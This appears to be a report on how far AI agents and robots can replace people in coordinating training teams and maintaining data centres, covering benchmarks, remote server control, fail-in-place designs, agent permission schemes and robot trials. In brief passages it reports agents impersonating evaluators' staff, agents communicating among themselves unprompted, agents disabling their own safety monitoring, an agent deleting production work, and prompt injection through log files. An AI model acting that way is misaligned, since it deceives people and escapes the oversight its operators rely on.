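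Most other workplace tests give the agent business software and written rules instead of people with competing interests, and the best scores on them are no higher. In EnterpriseOps-Gym, agents carry out long sequences of steps in company systems, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in July that Claude Fable 5 led with 51%. On human-resources tasks in tiny simulated companies, Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* lists GPT-6.2 Astra first with 43%. Agents rarely fail because they lack skill at operating tools. *Messier* (2026), which combines results from many benchmarks, puts the best performance on tests of calling software functions at 0.97 out of 1.

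Simulated companies also have little history. *WorkWorlds* (2026) points out that two well-known tests, EnterpriseOps-Gym and TheAgentCompany, lack the history and differing points of view that employees of a real company have, so they contain nothing like the loan of servers in the spring. *AutoBuddy* (2026) is closer to a training team's working environment, with imitations of Kubernetes, which assigns jobs to servers, and of an experiment-tracking tool. The agent also has to notice for itself that something needs doing, as the engineer did at lunch, but everything it could notice is in a file, a calendar or a message.

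### Agents in real teams

Anthropic's Claude Tag and Cognition's Devin, a software agent, can already join a team's chat channels, where some of this talk happens, and take requests from several people at once. Access to the channel gives an agent some of the information it needs, but it doesn't show whether colleagues will lend the agent their servers or change a plan because it asked. Devin, running on Claude Opus 5.5, passed 35.0% of CoworkerBench's days.

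The best field evidence from an AI company comes from Diviner, Meta's agent for investigating incidents. But Diviner advises people who already have the authority to act, so its success depends little on favours or persuasion. The Anthropic employee who recalled a "gift economy" of small favours described Claude doing the favours, not asking for them.

Asking people for things may get harder if they have reason to doubt who is asking. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an incident report on three events in October 2026, in which AI agents in an outside evaluation probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff. A company that has seen such incidents may reasonably want a person to confirm any request for servers.

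Agents can also coordinate with one another. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, found that large numbers of agents had communicated with each other without being asked to. *Harder Than the Task* cites this case as a sign of both the agents' abilities and the risks.

### A lasting human advantage, or missing access and memory?

Even enthusiasts tend to leave dealing with other people and the physical world out of their claims about AI. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, a definition that excludes both. Whether agents will catch up in these areas depends on why they struggle with them.

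If coordination is a lasting human advantage, models should improve at it more slowly than at everything else. Confidentiality fits that pattern. On CoworkerBench's confidentiality checks, the three weakest set-ups failed 48.2% of the time and the three strongest failed 31.4%, a drop of about a third. On all other checks, the failure rate dropped by about 70%, from 28.2% to 8.3%. Across 15 models, scores on the other checks had a correlation of 0.87 with Epoch's index of general capability, compared with 0.30 for confidentiality scores.

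That result comes from 36 checks, and human reviewers agreed with the automatic grader less often on these than on the rest. When Barres and colleagues excluded the models they had used to select tasks and those models' successors, nine models remained and the difference was no longer statistically clear. A slow improvement in discretion also doesn't prove that people are better at it, and the professionals in the same role were no better than the models.

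The rival explanation is that agents mostly lack access and memory. Hsu and Lu's results give it some support, because newer models found scattered facts far more often even though nobody told them who knew what. The poor performance of professionals at an unfamiliar company also supports it. They had years of work experience but had never worked with these colleagues, which suggests that part of a good colleague's advantage comes from familiarity with a particular workplace. An operator could give an agent some of that familiarity by letting it keep notes for months and read the team's old conversations. The operator could also authorize the agent to do some things without asking, such as borrowing up to 16 idle servers.

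Better access wouldn't stop an agent from misjudging which decisions it may make. In the television task, the agent already had the advertiser's contract, which contained the rule, in its files. Barres and colleagues also asked five models whether agents had handled their workdays well, without showing the models the checks. Four of the five objected to only 22% to 38% of the failed days. Claude Fable 5.2 noticed the unapproved offer to the advertiser but wrote that the agent had the authority to schedule the slot. The models seem to share a mistaken view of where an employee's authority ends, although clearer written rules might correct it.

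Coordination could matter less if AI systems did all the work. People need favours and lunchtime talk partly because each person knows different things and forgets some of them. Agents working for one operator could share a complete record and owe each other no favours. But they would still have to respect one another's responsibilities, and the simulated tests suggest they don't do this automatically. In both CoworkerBench and Hsu and Lu's experiment, the colleagues were already language models, and agents still overstepped or failed to get the information they needed.

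An operator could remove those divisions by giving one system all the knowledge and authority, but it might not want to. A lead who can refuse to delay a run is also a safeguard against an agent that is wrong about the firmware, and models that overlook each other's unauthorized actions would be poor replacements. Even then, the supplier would still be a separate company with its own reasons not to disclose the fault.

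## What remote access and designs that avoid repair can replace

Engineers were turning physical jobs into software commands long before AI agents could send them. An agent with the right permissions can use the same commands to do those jobs without physical access to the hardware. Some designs go further and let a cluster keep running even if nobody repairs its failed parts.

### Restarting and reinstalling servers from a distance

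A crashed server can't run a program to restart itself, so data-centre servers usually contain a baseboard management controller, which keeps working when the main processors have stopped. Imbue's engineers relied on these controllers during installation. DMTF, an industry standards body, defines the controller as an embedded device, typically an independent microprocessor, for monitoring and managing the computer that contains it.

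DMTF publishes Redfish, a common set of commands for managing servers. A program can read a server's state or reset the server by sending an ordinary web request (InfoQ, 2015). Supermicro's *Redfish Ref Guide 2.0a* covers resetting its servers, choosing what they boot from and updating their firmware. An AI agent that can send web requests needs no special equipment to do any of this.

Automated provisioning chains such commands together. A program sets the server to start from the network instead of its own drive, resets it, installs an operating system and the training software, and runs tests. Nobody has to visit the machine for these steps, but someone still has to unpack the server, mount it in the rack and make the connections that remote control depends on. A broken controller also requires a visit, and *Hyrax* (Lyu, You and colleagues, 2023) lists only one in a typical cloud server.

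Software can prevent some unnecessary visits too. In Azure, Microsoft's cloud, a program compares each server's parts and error logs with expected values. If something looks wrong, the system takes the server out of use, moves customers' work elsewhere and restarts the machine in a diagnostic mode. It creates a repair ticket if the diagnostics find a hardware problem. Similarly, in *AIReSim* (2026), a simulator of failures in AI clusters, most servers go through automated repair first, and technicians get those it doesn't fix.

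### Rewiring a network by command

Google can change many of the connections in its TPU clusters without sending a person to move cables, as would normally be necessary. The links between racks run through optical circuit switches, in which tiny mirrors steer light from one fibre to another. A command can tilt the mirrors and connect different racks within milliseconds. *TPU v4* (2023), Google's paper on the first TPU cluster to use these switches, compares the switches to a plugboard that can skip failed units.

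*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which each rack holds a "cube" of 64 accelerators in 16 servers, with fixed electrical cables inside the rack and 96 optical links leading out of it. Ironwood, Google's 2025 design, joins 144 cubes into a cluster of 9,216 accelerators. A job on 2,048 accelerators can use any 32 working cubes, wherever they are in the cluster. Four such jobs use 128 cubes and leave 16 spare.

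To see why this helps, suppose each server works 99.9% of the time and servers fail independently. If a job could run only on 512 particular servers, they would all be working at once only 60% of the time. But all 16 servers in a cube would be working 98.4% of the time. On average, only two or three of the 144 cubes would be out, so 16 spares would be ample.

The switches let Google bypass a faulty rack without sending someone to move cables, but someone still has to go and repair it. Jouppi's team also describes hardware that detects accelerators making calculation errors. Google uses the switches to remove those accelerators from production immediately and repairs them later. Because the switches connect whole cubes, one failed server can leave the 15 healthy ones in its rack idle. *LUMION* (2025), a research design, would avoid this by linking a single healthy accelerator to the neighbours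 of a failed one and restarting the job from its last checkpoint.

Optical switching also helps with commissioning, where ordinary spares are of little use. Google couldn't use its earlier TPU v3 clusters until staff had installed and tested all 1,024 accelerators and every cable, so one late component delayed the whole cluster. Since TPU v4, each cube has gone into production as soon as its own 64 accelerators and cables work, although the total amount of installation work is the same.

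The switches can also break. *ACOS* (2026), a proposal for networks built from many small optical switches, notes that a faulty switch disables every link that passes through it. Software can often locate the fault by finding what the failed links have in common, but someone must still replace the switch.

### Leaving broken parts in place

In a fail-in-place design, the operator switches off a broken part and keeps using the rest of the machine. Azure normally took the whole server offline until a technician replaced the part. The median repair took three days, but the slowest 1% took 190 days or more. About 2% of servers were waiting for repair at any time.

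A typical server has at least 24 memory modules, six drives and six fans, so it can run without one of them. If diagnostics point to a fault in one, Hyrax, the system that Lyu and colleagues built for Azure, can disable that part, test the server and return it to service with slightly less capacity. Hyrax disables at most two parts of any type. A technician still handles faults in parts that the server has only one of, such as the motherboard.

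Hyrax also avoids a diagnosis that would otherwise require physical work. A memory module can appear faulty because its chips have failed or because its connector is dirty, and a technician might have to reseat the module to find out which. Hyrax disables the whole path to the module, which works in either case.

In simulations of 66 Azure clusters over six years, fail-in-place operation cut the number of repairs by 50–60% while supporting the same customer workloads. Server repairs took up about half of Azure technicians' hours, so this would save roughly 25–30% of their total time if all repairs took equally long. Technicians would still have to maintain power, cooling and networks. The real deployment covered only a few types of part on some clusters for a few months.

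Training clusters would probably benefit less from fail-in-place. Azure can give a weakened server to customers who rent small virtual machines and won't notice the difference, but in synchronous training such a server can hold up thousands of others. Fail-in-place also suits a spare fan or drive better than an accelerator. But liquid cooling makes repairs considerably slower, according to Lyu's team, so avoiding them is more valuable. Google has used liquid cooling in all its training clusters since 2018.

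### Data centres that nobody can enter

The most ambitious fail-in-place designs do without technicians. The 2006 paper *Architecture for Modular Data Centers* proposed packing servers into shipping containers with enough redundancy to run without hardware maintenance for their whole service life. Microsoft later tried something similar, sealing 855 servers in a steel vessel and leaving it on the seabed off Scotland for about two years.

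Only six of those servers failed, compared with eight of 135 in a similar test on land, according to TechRadar. Microsoft's *Project Natick* page lists the underwater failure rate as one-eighth of the land rate. That ratio is uncertain because so few servers failed, and the land rate could plausibly have been anywhere from three to 24 times the underwater rate.

The absence of people may have been part of the reason. Microsoft's suspected causes of failure on land, quoted in Fortune (2020), include oxygen, humidity, changing temperatures and bumps from people replacing parts. Imbue's technicians had similar trouble with cables that came loose during other repairs. If visits cause faults, avoiding one visit may also prevent a later visit. But the capsule was also filled with nitrogen, so the test can't separate the effect of the nitrogen from the effect of keeping technicians out.

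Nobody could repair the failed servers, and *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) points out that losses would build up over a longer deployment. Software moved work to the remaining servers. This was easy for projects such as Folding at Home, which divides its calculations into separate pieces, but would be harder for a training run that needs all its servers at once. Microsoft has since stopped building underwater data centres, although its head of cloud operations told an interviewer that the project had worked.

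Orbit is an even harder place to send a technician. Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, estimates what it would take to keep one megawatt of computing running there. The design has ten active nodes, which are separate spacecraft, and 200 replaceable compute cartridges. This working hardware weighs 40–59 tonnes. Designing for maintenance adds:

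- 3–7.5 tonnes of replaceable fittings, valves, robots and tools
- 2–2.5 tonnes of spare parts
- a reserve node of 4–6 tonnes

The additions come to 9–16 tonnes, or about a quarter of the mass of the working hardware.

The design includes a reserve node because a replacement from Earth would take about 180 days. Suppose the cluster loses a node, and with it a tenth of its capacity, once every five years. Waiting for the replacement would reduce average capacity by 1%, whereas switching on the reserve within a day would reduce it by about 0.0055%. The design also stocks spare cartridges to cover this delay. Turyshev assumes that 24 cartridges fail each year, so an average of 12 would fail during a six-month wait. Because some waits would see more failures than average, the design stocks 21 spares, enough for about 99% of them.

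Replacing whole nodes instead of repairing them would be simpler, but if computing hardware needs an upgrade every four years, the new nodes would total 12.5 tonnes a year, ten times the mass of new cartridges alone. Upgrades and other planned replacements make up most of the physical work in Turyshev's model, at 323–349 operations a year compared with about 70 for failures. Even a cluster that tolerates every failure would therefore need hundreds of operations a year. If a connector jammed or a latch bent and robots couldn't fix it, the last resort would be a visit by astronauts.

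These are planning assumptions, since nobody has operated such a data centre. Mass also matters far more in orbit than on the ground, where an operator can more easily add spare servers.

### How many servers slow repairs keep out of use

The average number of machines out of service for repair equals the number of failures per day times the number of days each repair takes, including time spent waiting for a technician or a part. For a cluster of about 12,500 servers with eight accelerators each, Meta's expected failure rate comes to 80 failures a day.

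| Average time per repair | Servers out of use on average | Share of the cluster | Spares needed to cover 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 80 | 0.6% | about 101 |
| 3 days | 240 | 1.9% | about 277 |
| 7 days | 560 | 4.5% | about 616 |

The last column is calculated the same way as Turyshev's stock of cartridges and assumes that failures are independent. A power cut or a bad batch of parts, which can cause several failures together, would require more spares.

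The calculation overstates the loss because it assumes that every failure removes a server until someone repairs it. Many failures end with a reboot, a retry or a code change. If only a quarter of failures led to a repair, week-long repairs would keep 140 servers out of service, or 1.1% of the cluster.

A few very slow repairs can matter as much as the typical one. Suppose 99 repairs out of 100 take three days and one takes 190, roughly in line with Azure's figures. The average repair then takes almost five days, and about 390 servers are out of service instead of 240. Sending technicians faster wouldn't help much if the slowest repairs are waiting for a part from the supplier.

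With enough spares, a training run doesn't have to wait for any of these repairs. In an example from *AIReSim*, a job that needs 4,096 servers gets 16 extra ones on standby. If those run out, the operator can draw on a larger pool, and the job stalls only if that runs out too. But covering week-long repairs in the larger cluster would tie up 616 servers, whose nearly 5,000 accelerators could otherwise be used for training. Cutting the repair time to one day would free about 515 of those servers. This is also why Wen and colleagues count lower spending on spare capacity among the benefits of Google's repair software.

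Spares can't make up for abandoning repair at this failure rate. If each of the 80 daily failures removed a server for good, the cluster would lose 4,800 servers, or 38%, during a 60-day run. Even if only one failure in ten did so, the cluster would lose 480. Microsoft's capsule could do without repairs because it lost only six servers in two years.

### What AI agents may do without approval

An agent can do many jobs through remote commands, but the operator decides which commands it may use. Some operators already let agents change live systems. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) mentions an Azure agent that works across an organisation's infrastructure, and a trial at the telecommunications company Telstra in which agents respond to an outage by moving critical network applications to healthy hardware.

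*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a more developed system that runs in production on a large cloud network. One agent classifies the incident, a second plans the repair, a third carries it out and a fourth checks the result. They act through "skills", small tools that each have specified capabilities, inputs and required permissions. Before making a change, the system determines which services a failure would affect and whether enough backup equipment is available. If the final check fails, the system restores the previous settings.

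The agents gain authority in stages for each type of incident. At first they only suggest actions, then they act with prior approval, and later they act alone and people review the results. Eventually they can handle approved types of incident without human involvement. They gain more authority if they have a good record and automatically lose it after too many failures.

Malik, who works on Azure's network, reports that the system resolves more than 90% of well-understood faults without human help, in minutes instead of hours. It takes unnecessary action in under 5% of cases, none of which affected customers. Unfamiliar faults still go to people. Malik doesn't say how many incidents there were or what share of all faults counts as well understood, so these figures can't show how much of the network team's work its agents have taken over.

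Other systems limit agents to different tasks. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes agents that run scientific computing jobs, and *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes rules for agents that manage servers through Kubernetes.

| System | What agents may do alone | What needs approval or is off limits |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud network, Malik | Repair approved types of fault, within limits | Unfamiliar faults, uncertain diagnoses and changes that could affect too much equipment go to people |
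| Scientific computing, *PegasusAI Studio* | Read data and edit files in the user's own work folders | Other higher-risk changes and every job submission need approval |
| Kubernetes proposal, *Containing the Autonomous Operator* | Read production data and draft changes | Changes to production need approval; deletions there are forbidden |

In the Kubernetes proposal, each approval covers one exact command and then expires, so an agent approved to restart one service can't use that approval to restart another. The approver also sees the agent's reasons for the command and a preview of what it would change.

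Many people who run infrastructure would let AI do much less than Malik's system does. *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) surveyed software developers, 101 of whom answered questions about infrastructure and operations. About 41% wanted AI to help work out which services an incident affected and what might have caused it, but respondents wanted humans to control changes to production. One wrote that AI "does not get any permissions to do anything but read and alert."

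Agents call for caution partly because they are less predictable than older automation. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) explains that operators came to trust ordinary scripts because a script does the same thing every time. An agent's actions depend on its reasoning and on the text it reads, so an attacker could influence it by hiding instructions in a log file. It is also hard to predict what an agent might achieve by combining several harmless-looking tools. The paper proposes requiring stronger authorisation for riskier changes, up to approval by several people.

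Actual incidents also give operators reason to worry. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described an agent that had access to a production server and erased months of work. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

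Requiring approval can delay a repair for hours even when nobody needs to touch the machine. An agent that finds the right command at 2 a.m. may have to wait until morning for someone to approve it. The operator can shorten that wait by keeping someone on call or by approving safe, reversible actions in advance. *PegasusAI Studio* would let agents resubmit a repaired job on their own only after evidence that they can do it reliably without human correction. An operator could apply the same test to restarting a server or switching in a spare. Those actions happen often enough to build up a record quickly, and a mistake with one server usually does little damage. A firmware update for the whole cluster is a much worse candidate, and Turyshev would require two people or two separate authorities to approve it.

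## Laboratory and field trials of data-centre robots

Some repairs still need a person or robot to handle a part at the rack. A robot could in principle follow the instructions that Google's diagnosis software now gives to technicians. Robots have reseated transceivers and replugged cables in laboratories, and Meta is testing several kinds of robot in its data centres.

### Why plugging in a cable is hard for a robot

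To plug in a network cable, a technician nudges the neighbouring cables aside, feels for the port and stops pushing when the connector clicks, each of which is difficult for a robot.

*Robust Optical Transceiver Manipulation in Cluttered Cable Environments*, a 2025 Microsoft paper by Sarantopoulos, Liu and colleagues, reports that one network switch can hold up to 96 transceivers and a rack can hold many switches, so hundreds of fibre cables run in front of the equipment. *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (He, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) describes racks in which less than a millimetre separates neighbouring cables. The cables hide many of the ports from a camera.

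Cables also bend, so a robot can't predict their movement as well as it can a rigid box's. A cable may slide, twist or drag others along when pushed, so a map of the cables can be out of date as soon as the robot touches one. The cable in the gripper may also sag and tilt the connector.

The connector then has to line up with the port to within a fraction of a millimetre. By then the gripper and connector often block the camera's view, so the robot has to rely on touch. If it pushes too hard or in the wrong place, it can damage the port or loosen a neighbouring link. A robot repairing an idle server could stop a healthy synchronous training run by knocking one cable.

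### Microsoft's reseating robot

Microsoft's researchers started with reseating, which doesn't require the robot to find an empty port, because the transceiver never comes all the way out. Sarantopoulos and colleagues describe the process:

1. Two cameras photograph the transceiver's pull tab, the strip that a technician pulls to release it. Software separates the tab from the background and marks five points on it. Comparing the two images gives the position of each point in three dimensions.
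2. The robot maps the nearby cables from six images, which takes seconds. A better map of the whole switch takes several minutes and images from more than 50 positions.
3. A search program looks for the shortest path to a point just below the tip of the tab. The gripper may push cables out of the way, but it must not lift them. A cable that it lifted would stay above the gripper and could get caught when the gripper closed.
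4. The gripper follows the path and stops below the tab. The approach counts as successful if the gripper is within a millimetre of its goal and the only cable above it belongs to the right transceiver.
5. The gripper moves forward, closes on the transceiver and reseats it.

Data centres restrict access, so real training images were hard to collect. The researchers instead generated 10,000 artificial pull tabs with different bends and twists and trained the software to find the five points on them.

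The robot succeeded in 25 of 30 real trials (83.3%), each with a new arrangement of cables. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 66% to 93%. The planning program succeeded in 92.6% of 1,000 simulated scenes, but the simulation gave it the exact position of every cable and ended before the robot had to grasp anything.

Most of the real failures happened at the edges of the switch, where ties pull the cables into tight bundles. The robot generally did not harm neighbouring cables, but the tests used only moderate clutter, with a single row of cables and some free space between them. The cameras also could not handle upside-down or sideways pull tabs, and black tabs were hard to see in dark surroundings.

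A robot with this success rate could already save technicians some visits if its failures do no damage. Out of 100 reseating jobs, it would complete about 83 and leave 17 for a technician. But if it also loosened a working link in one attempt out of ten, it would create ten new faults, some on servers in the middle of a run. The damage rate therefore matters as much as the success rate, and 30 trials are too few to measure it well.

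### Touch and chopsticks

Putting a connector into an empty port requires more precise control. Microsoft's *CRAFT*, a project page on data-centre robotics, describes a robot that inserts both ordinary network plugs and the larger connectors of optical transceivers by touch. The robot measures the forces on the connector and gives way slightly when it meets resistance. It uses those forces to work out whether the connector is touching the panel, the edge of the port or the inside of the port, and adjusts its position before pushing further.

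An earlier robot built by He and colleagues used cameras to line the connector up with its socket, then pushed. If the force readings showed that the connector had not gone in, the robot searched for the socket by moving the connector in a small spiral until it slid into place.

Microsoft's robot removed and replaced every connector on a switch for NVIDIA's GB200 accelerators. The project page mentions a "high success rate" but does not give the rate or the number of attempts.

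In denser clutter, a gripper can't reach the port without catching other cables. Microsoft designed a tool modelled on chopsticks, which slides between the cables and spreads them to clear a space around one port. One robot arm holds the space open while a second inserts the transceiver. The tool is designed to move cables safely without measuring force or planning for each cable separately. Microsoft tested it with random cable arrangements, in simulation and on two real arms, and reports complete insertions but again no success rate. Within this work, only the reseating trials have a published success rate.

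Microsoft Research's *Future AI Infrastructure* sets out a plan for robots to handle hardware from the first assembly of a rack to its removal. It lists fibre cleaning among the jobs its robots perform.

### Cleaning a connector on an empty board

He et al., at the chipmaker Analog Devices, tested a robot that cleans fibre connectors on a model of a data-centre rack. The robot has to unplug a connector, brush its end against a mock cleaning pad and plug it back in. A person first guided the robot through about 100 demonstrations of each phase, and the control software learned to imitate them.

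The team tested six combinations of sensors in 48 trials each. A single camera on the robot's wrist scored 36%. The best set-up, with a second camera watching the scene, scored 76%. Seeing from two angles mainly improved how well the robot grasped the connector. Plugging the connector back in remained the hardest phase, and it was the only one in which feedback from a force sensor helped.

The 76% score is the sum of successful grasps and successful insertions divided by 96, so a robot that grasped the connector every time and never put it back would score 50%. In the best set-up, successful grasps and insertions totalled 73. The reported range for grasping was 88–98%, or 42 to 47 of the 48 trials, which leaves 26 to 31 successful insertions. The robot therefore finished the whole cleaning job in 54–65% of trials, a lower share than the 76% score.

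These trials also used the easiest version of the board, with no other cables on it. The two-fingered gripper was too clumsy to work among closely packed cables. Even on the empty board, the software failed when someone removed a red plastic block from the background, and again when a cable ran differently along the robot's arm. The engineers fixed these problems by cropping the images and using pulleys to keep the arm's cables in place, but they acknowledge that the software had learned to rely on irrelevant parts of the scene. In a working data centre, where people move ladders, boxes and cables every day, they could not correct for each change by hand.

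### Meta's trials in working data centres

Meta is testing robots from Watney Robotics, Kinova and ABB. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) summarises reporting by WIRED, which interviewed current and former Meta workers. At the company's campus in Altoona, Iowa, two Watney robots with two arms each have worked on cabling since June 2025. They are slower than technicians, and people supervise them. A Kinova arm switches servers off and on, and ABB machines reseat components at the Prometheus data centre in Ohio.

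TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, adds that the Ohio machine resembles a scissor lift with a robot arm. It also describes a simple finger-like device that presses the power button on small computers such as Mac minis. Operators can already restart most data-centre servers remotely, so robots that press buttons are probably most useful for machines without a working management controller.

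Reseating and cabling matter more, but neither article gives their success rate, the number of jobs completed or how often supervisors had to step in. It is also unclear how closely people watch the Kinova and ABB machines. The trials show that Meta considers these robots worth testing near real equipment for more than a year, but not that they save technicians' time, since a supervisor watching a slow robot swap a cable could have done it faster.

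One Meta worker told WIRED that a successful cable-swapping system could eventually remove up to 80% of the workload in some roles. TechRadar overstated this estimate by omitting "some roles" from its headline and writing in its summary that the worker feared robots could replace 80% of technicians. Meta says it needs more skilled workers, not fewer.

Meta has acknowledged internally that its robots are not equipped for the intensive cabling of NVIDIA's GB300 systems. This is a serious limitation because AI companies install hardware like the GB300 to train and run large models. Microsoft's demonstration on the earlier GB200 does not necessarily contradict Meta's assessment, since replacing the connectors on one switch is a much smaller job than cabling a whole system, and Microsoft's robot may have had more time and space.

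Meta has used self-driving machines to move racks and track inventory for several years, but even these simpler robots have trouble in real buildings. The inventory robots can get stuck on corners and cables, and their greyscale cameras can't tell a green indicator light from a red one. Workers complain about the time the machines spend charging and have to move some machines between buildings by hand. Helen Oleynikova, who runs Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that the field had seen "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution."

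### Robots that build AI servers

Factories are an easier setting for robots than data centres, because workers can put each part in the same position every time and there are no live cables nearby. Even so, robots are only beginning to do the fiddly parts of assembling AI servers.

In October 2026, NVIDIA and the manufacturer Foxconn (Hon Hai) announced that robots had improved the success rates of critical steps in assembling the GB300 NVL72, a rack-sized AI system (Focus Taiwan, *Nvidia, Hon Hai use robots to improve GB300 assembly success rates*, 2026). According to ServerNews' *Машины, которые делают машины* (2026), a Russian report based partly on NVIDIA's own account, the robots assemble trays that NVIDIA uses to test its systems before shipping them. They fit a busbar, a metal bar that carries power, and screw it in place at 16 points. They also plug in four connectors with cables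 attached.

| Step | Success rate | Target | Time | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the busbar | over 95% | 99.5% | 160 seconds | 124 seconds |
| Plugging in the four cables | 90–95% | | about 160 seconds, at 40 seconds each | 72 seconds |

The robots take more than twice as long as NVIDIA wants to connect the flexible cables, but they are closer to their target speed with the rigid bar. If the 90–95% success rate applies to each cable separately and failures are independent, all four cables would go in correctly 66–81% of the time. ServerNews reports that the technology isn't ready for mass use, partly because the robots still have trouble coordinating with each other when connecting the cables.

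NVIDIA chose adaptable robots because it makes these trays in fairly small numbers and changes the design often, so a fixed production line would not pay off. Operators have the same problem when connector positions change with each generation of servers. Foxconn also uses wheeled humanoid robots in its factories. According to NVIDIA, they move parts, use two arms together and tighten screws with controlled force.

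If a cluster has 9,600 accelerators and each needs one network cable, a robot that succeeds 95% of the time leaves 480 bad connections for people to find and fix, while one that succeeds 99.5% of the time leaves 48.

### Robots on the building site

Robots are further along in construction, where some jobs are large, repetitive and far from anything fragile. A data centre needs thousands of precisely placed holes in its concrete floor to anchor racks and the supports for overhead equipment. Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* describes a fleet of drilling robots from the toolmaker DEWALT and August Robotics. In a pilot with a large cloud company, the robots reportedly drilled more than 90,000 holes, 99.97% of them in the right place and at the right depth.

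The manufacturers also claim that the robots work up to ten times faster than traditional methods and saved about 80 weeks across ten projects. The savings would depend on whether drilling was on the critical path at each site. Ticong (2026), in *Meta's Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots*, reports that robots from Built Robotics are also helping to build the solar power supply for Meta's Hyperion data centre.

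Faster construction could let training start weeks earlier, but it does not speed up the later work of connecting and repairing servers, where one bad plug can delay a rack.

### Transfer matters more than speed

Epoch AI's 2026 review of robotics assesses robots on specific tasks in industry, homes and navigation. It finds that the main bottleneck is transfer, the ability to handle new objects and settings without much retraining. This helps explain why a robot can drill 90,000 holes almost perfectly and still struggle with a cable. Developers rarely demonstrate transfer, since most train a robot for one task in one place and show it doing that task there.

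Data-centre equipment and cabling vary more than they appear to. Pull tabs differ in shape, size and colour, technicians route cables in their own ways, and new hardware arrives every year or so. Microsoft's reseating robot needs a three-dimensional model of each switch in advance. The cleaning job studied by He and colleagues required about 100 demonstrations for each of its three phases, or roughly 300 in all. An operator could justify that work for a connector it uses by the thousand, but would have to repeat some of it when the connector changed. The robot would therefore be least prepared when a new type of server is being commissioned, which is also when Google's diagnosis software has the least data.

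Speed is a smaller problem. Epoch AI estimates that most robots are three to ten times slower than people, but notes that a robot can work 20 hours a day. In that time, a robot three times slower than a person would do nearly seven hours of human work, almost a full shift, while one ten times slower would do only two hours.

A slow robot may finish a repair before a technician does. Suppose a technician can reseat a transceiver in five minutes but takes four hours to arrive. A robot already in the aisle that needs 50 minutes would finish more than three hours earlier. Speed matters more during installation because thousands of connections have to be made before the cluster can open, although an operator could compensate by buying more robots.

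Cable work ranks low in Epoch AI's review. The test task is to connect the cables inside a desktop computer's case, and no robot had attempted all of it. In one experiment, a robot plugged in four types of connector without failing, taking 27 seconds for each, but the connectors were rigid and easy to reach. The battery maker CATL claims that its humanoid robots plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. If that is true, today's robots can handle flexible cables in at least some settings. However, a factory can present the same battery pack in the same position thousands of times, and a data centre can't do that with its racks.

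Robots that pick items in warehouses can work reliably when the setting suits them. Some handle thousands of kinds of object, and roboticists told Epoch AI that reliability in such deployments exceeds 99%. Amazon's Vulcan robot works in an area without people and calls for help when it can't handle an item. A data-centre robot could also call for help with a difficult port, but only if it recognised the difficulty before it damaged something.

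### From a demonstration to unsupervised service

Epoch AI sorts tasks into five categories, from early research to commercial production. The higher categories require more evidence, and of a different kind. In a demonstration, the developers choose the equipment, lighting and cable arrangement, and can publish their best attempt. This is enough to prove that the robot can do the job at least once. Microsoft's work on the GB200 switch is a demonstration of this kind. Its 30 reseating trials are somewhat stronger evidence because Microsoft varied the cables and counted the failures.

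A supervised pilot adds real equipment and unexpected problems, but it can also hide how much people contribute. If a supervisor straightens a cable before the robot starts, or stops the arm before it hits something, the job may still be recorded as a success for the robot. A useful record would list every intervention, every damaged link and the total staff time. Operators could then work out whether the robot reduced their work or only changed it.

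In unsupervised service, the robot has to detect its own mistakes and either correct them or stop safely. Rare failures matter much more at this stage, and ruling them out takes a lot of data. Even if Microsoft's robot had succeeded in all 30 trials, its true failure rate could still have been almost 10%. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot meets NVIDIA's target of 99.5% would take about 600 successes in a row. No such record has been published for the cabling or reseating trials at Microsoft, Analog Devices or Meta.

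### Language models that operate robots

An AI agent could benefit from a robot without controlling its every movement, either by writing the robot's software or by giving orders to a robot that already has the necessary skills. Anthropic has tested how well its Claude models can work with an unfamiliar robot.

In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, tried to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. Anthropic randomly split them into two teams and let only one use Claude. That team finished its tasks in about half the time and was the only one to make much progress towards fetching the ball automatically.

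Less than a year later, a newer model did most of the job alone. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 a laptop connected to the robot. A researcher only plugged it in, entered the first instructions and approved commands. Both human teams had completed four of the same tasks, which included connecting to the robot's camera and to its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. The team without Claude had taken 361 minutes on these four tasks, and the team with Claude had taken 181. The model needed less than ten minutes on average over three trials.

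Claude still couldn't fetch the ball. It steered the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but with too little control. People using a handheld controller succeeded after some practice by watching the ball drift and correcting each push. Inserting a connector requires similar corrections on a much smaller scale. Ilie and colleagues think current models could probably program the robot to fetch the ball with more time and better supporting software. One of their coworkers with robotics experience had already done so. The experiment used a finished robot that could already walk, so it provides little evidence on whether Claude could teach a robot a new physical skill.

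In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) let coding agents from three companies train two-armed robots to perform delicate jobs, including seating an accelerator in a motherboard socket. For each job, people first helped the agents build limits to keep the robot safe, a way to reset the scene and an automatic check for success. The agents then worked alone. They changed the training software, ran the robot, studied the recordings and tried again.

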